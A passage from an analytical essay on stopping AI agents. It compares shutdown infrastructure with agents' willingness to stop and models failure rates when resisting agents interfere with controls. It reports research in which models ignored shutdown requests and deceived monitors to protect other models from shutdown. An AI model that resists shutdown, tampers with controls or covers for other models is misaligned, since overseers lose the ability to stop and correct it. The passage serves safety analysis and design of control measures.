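or 0.1% of stops. But a resisting agent might interfere with the infrastructure. If this raises the infrastructure's failure rate to 50%, both fail in 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5% of stops. That is 25 times as many, or 25 failed stops in every 1,000 instead of one.

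| Situation | Agent fails to comply | Infrastructure fails when the agent doesn't comply | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Resisting agents interfere | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Agents interfere but are ten times more willing | 0.5% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Agents interfere but the controls are better protected | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

These figures are illustrative, and the 50% is the hardest to estimate. Drills with cooperative agents would measure the 2% failure rate but not the 50%, so a team also needs drills in which a substitute for the agent resists shutdown.

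The joint failure rate also depends on why agents don't comply. In *ShutdownMod*, many simply carried on with their task, which doesn't make a revoked token any more likely to work. Suppose 4.9% of shutdown requests meet an agent that carries on and 0.1% meet one that attacks the controls, and that the controls fail 2% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. The joint failure rate is then 0.049 × 0.02 + 0.001 × 0.5, or about 0.15%, and the attacks account for about a third of it.

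A language model that monitors the agents might fail to report one that needs stopping. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reported on research in which models used deception to try to prevent the shutdown of other models. Using a different model as the monitor could help, unless it shares this tendency. A simple program that counts payments doesn't have this weakness, but it detects fewer kinds of problem.

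The calculation also assumes that either the agent or the infrastructure could stop the work on its own. But even a willing orchestrator can't stop the $18,400 payment already in the queue, so the failure rate for that payment is the infrastructure's 2%.

### Substitute, backstop or complement

Perez comes closest to treating infrastructure as a substitute for an agent's willingness to stop. He argues that instructions and training can't reliably enforce a stop, so enforcement must rest on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent.

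Infrastructure can replace a willing agent in a narrow deployment where every important action passes through a few checkpoints, the agent can't tamper with them, and a sudden stop is safe. One example is an agent that can only submit payments to a single well-protected service. The operator still has to notice the fault, but doesn't have to trust the agent.

Soares and colleagues come closest to treating infrastructure as a backstop. They argue that a project should be abandoned if it can't produce corrigible agents. They are right if an agent is capable enough to find routes its operators haven't thought of, because nobody could then show that the controls mediated all its actions or were out of its reach. They may also be right about weaker agents with administrator rights over their own infrastructure, although removing those rights would be easier than making the agents reliably willing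 to shut down.

Making agents willing to shut down can also worsen their performance. Thorstad examines a training method that discourages agents from preferring longer runs to shorter ones, so that they have no reason to avoid shutdown. If an agent could collect one coin in a short run or ten in a long one, choosing between the two at random would yield 5.5 coins on average instead of ten. He argues that the evidence for catastrophic resistance is too weak to assume that such losses are justified. His argument is more persuasive where good infrastructure already limits the damage a resisting agent can do.

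The third position is that infrastructure and willingness complement each other. OpenAI took this view in its 2023 paper on governing agents, which called for both agents that shut down gracefully and users who can terminate them. Perez cites a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues in which an agent ranks a stop command above every other goal, but the proposal works only if the surrounding infrastructure "can handle the resulting transition to a safe state".

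*ShutdownMod* provides some of the best evidence for this position, because adding a signature check made most models more willing to stop even though the models were not changed. Willing agents can also make the infrastructure work better. An agent that reports its unfinished work makes an orderly wind-down easier, and one that registers every subagent makes the registry more complete.

Most current distributed deployments should probably use both infrastructure and the agent's cooperation, because their checkpoints have gaps and models usually, but not always, comply. The operator should design the stop to work even if the agent ignores it, and use the agent's cooperation to find remaining work and finish it safely. In the accounts-payable deployment, the operator could revoke the payment credentials first and then ask the orchestrator what else it had started. Its answer might reveal the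 request to the supplier's agent, but the operator should check it against the logs.
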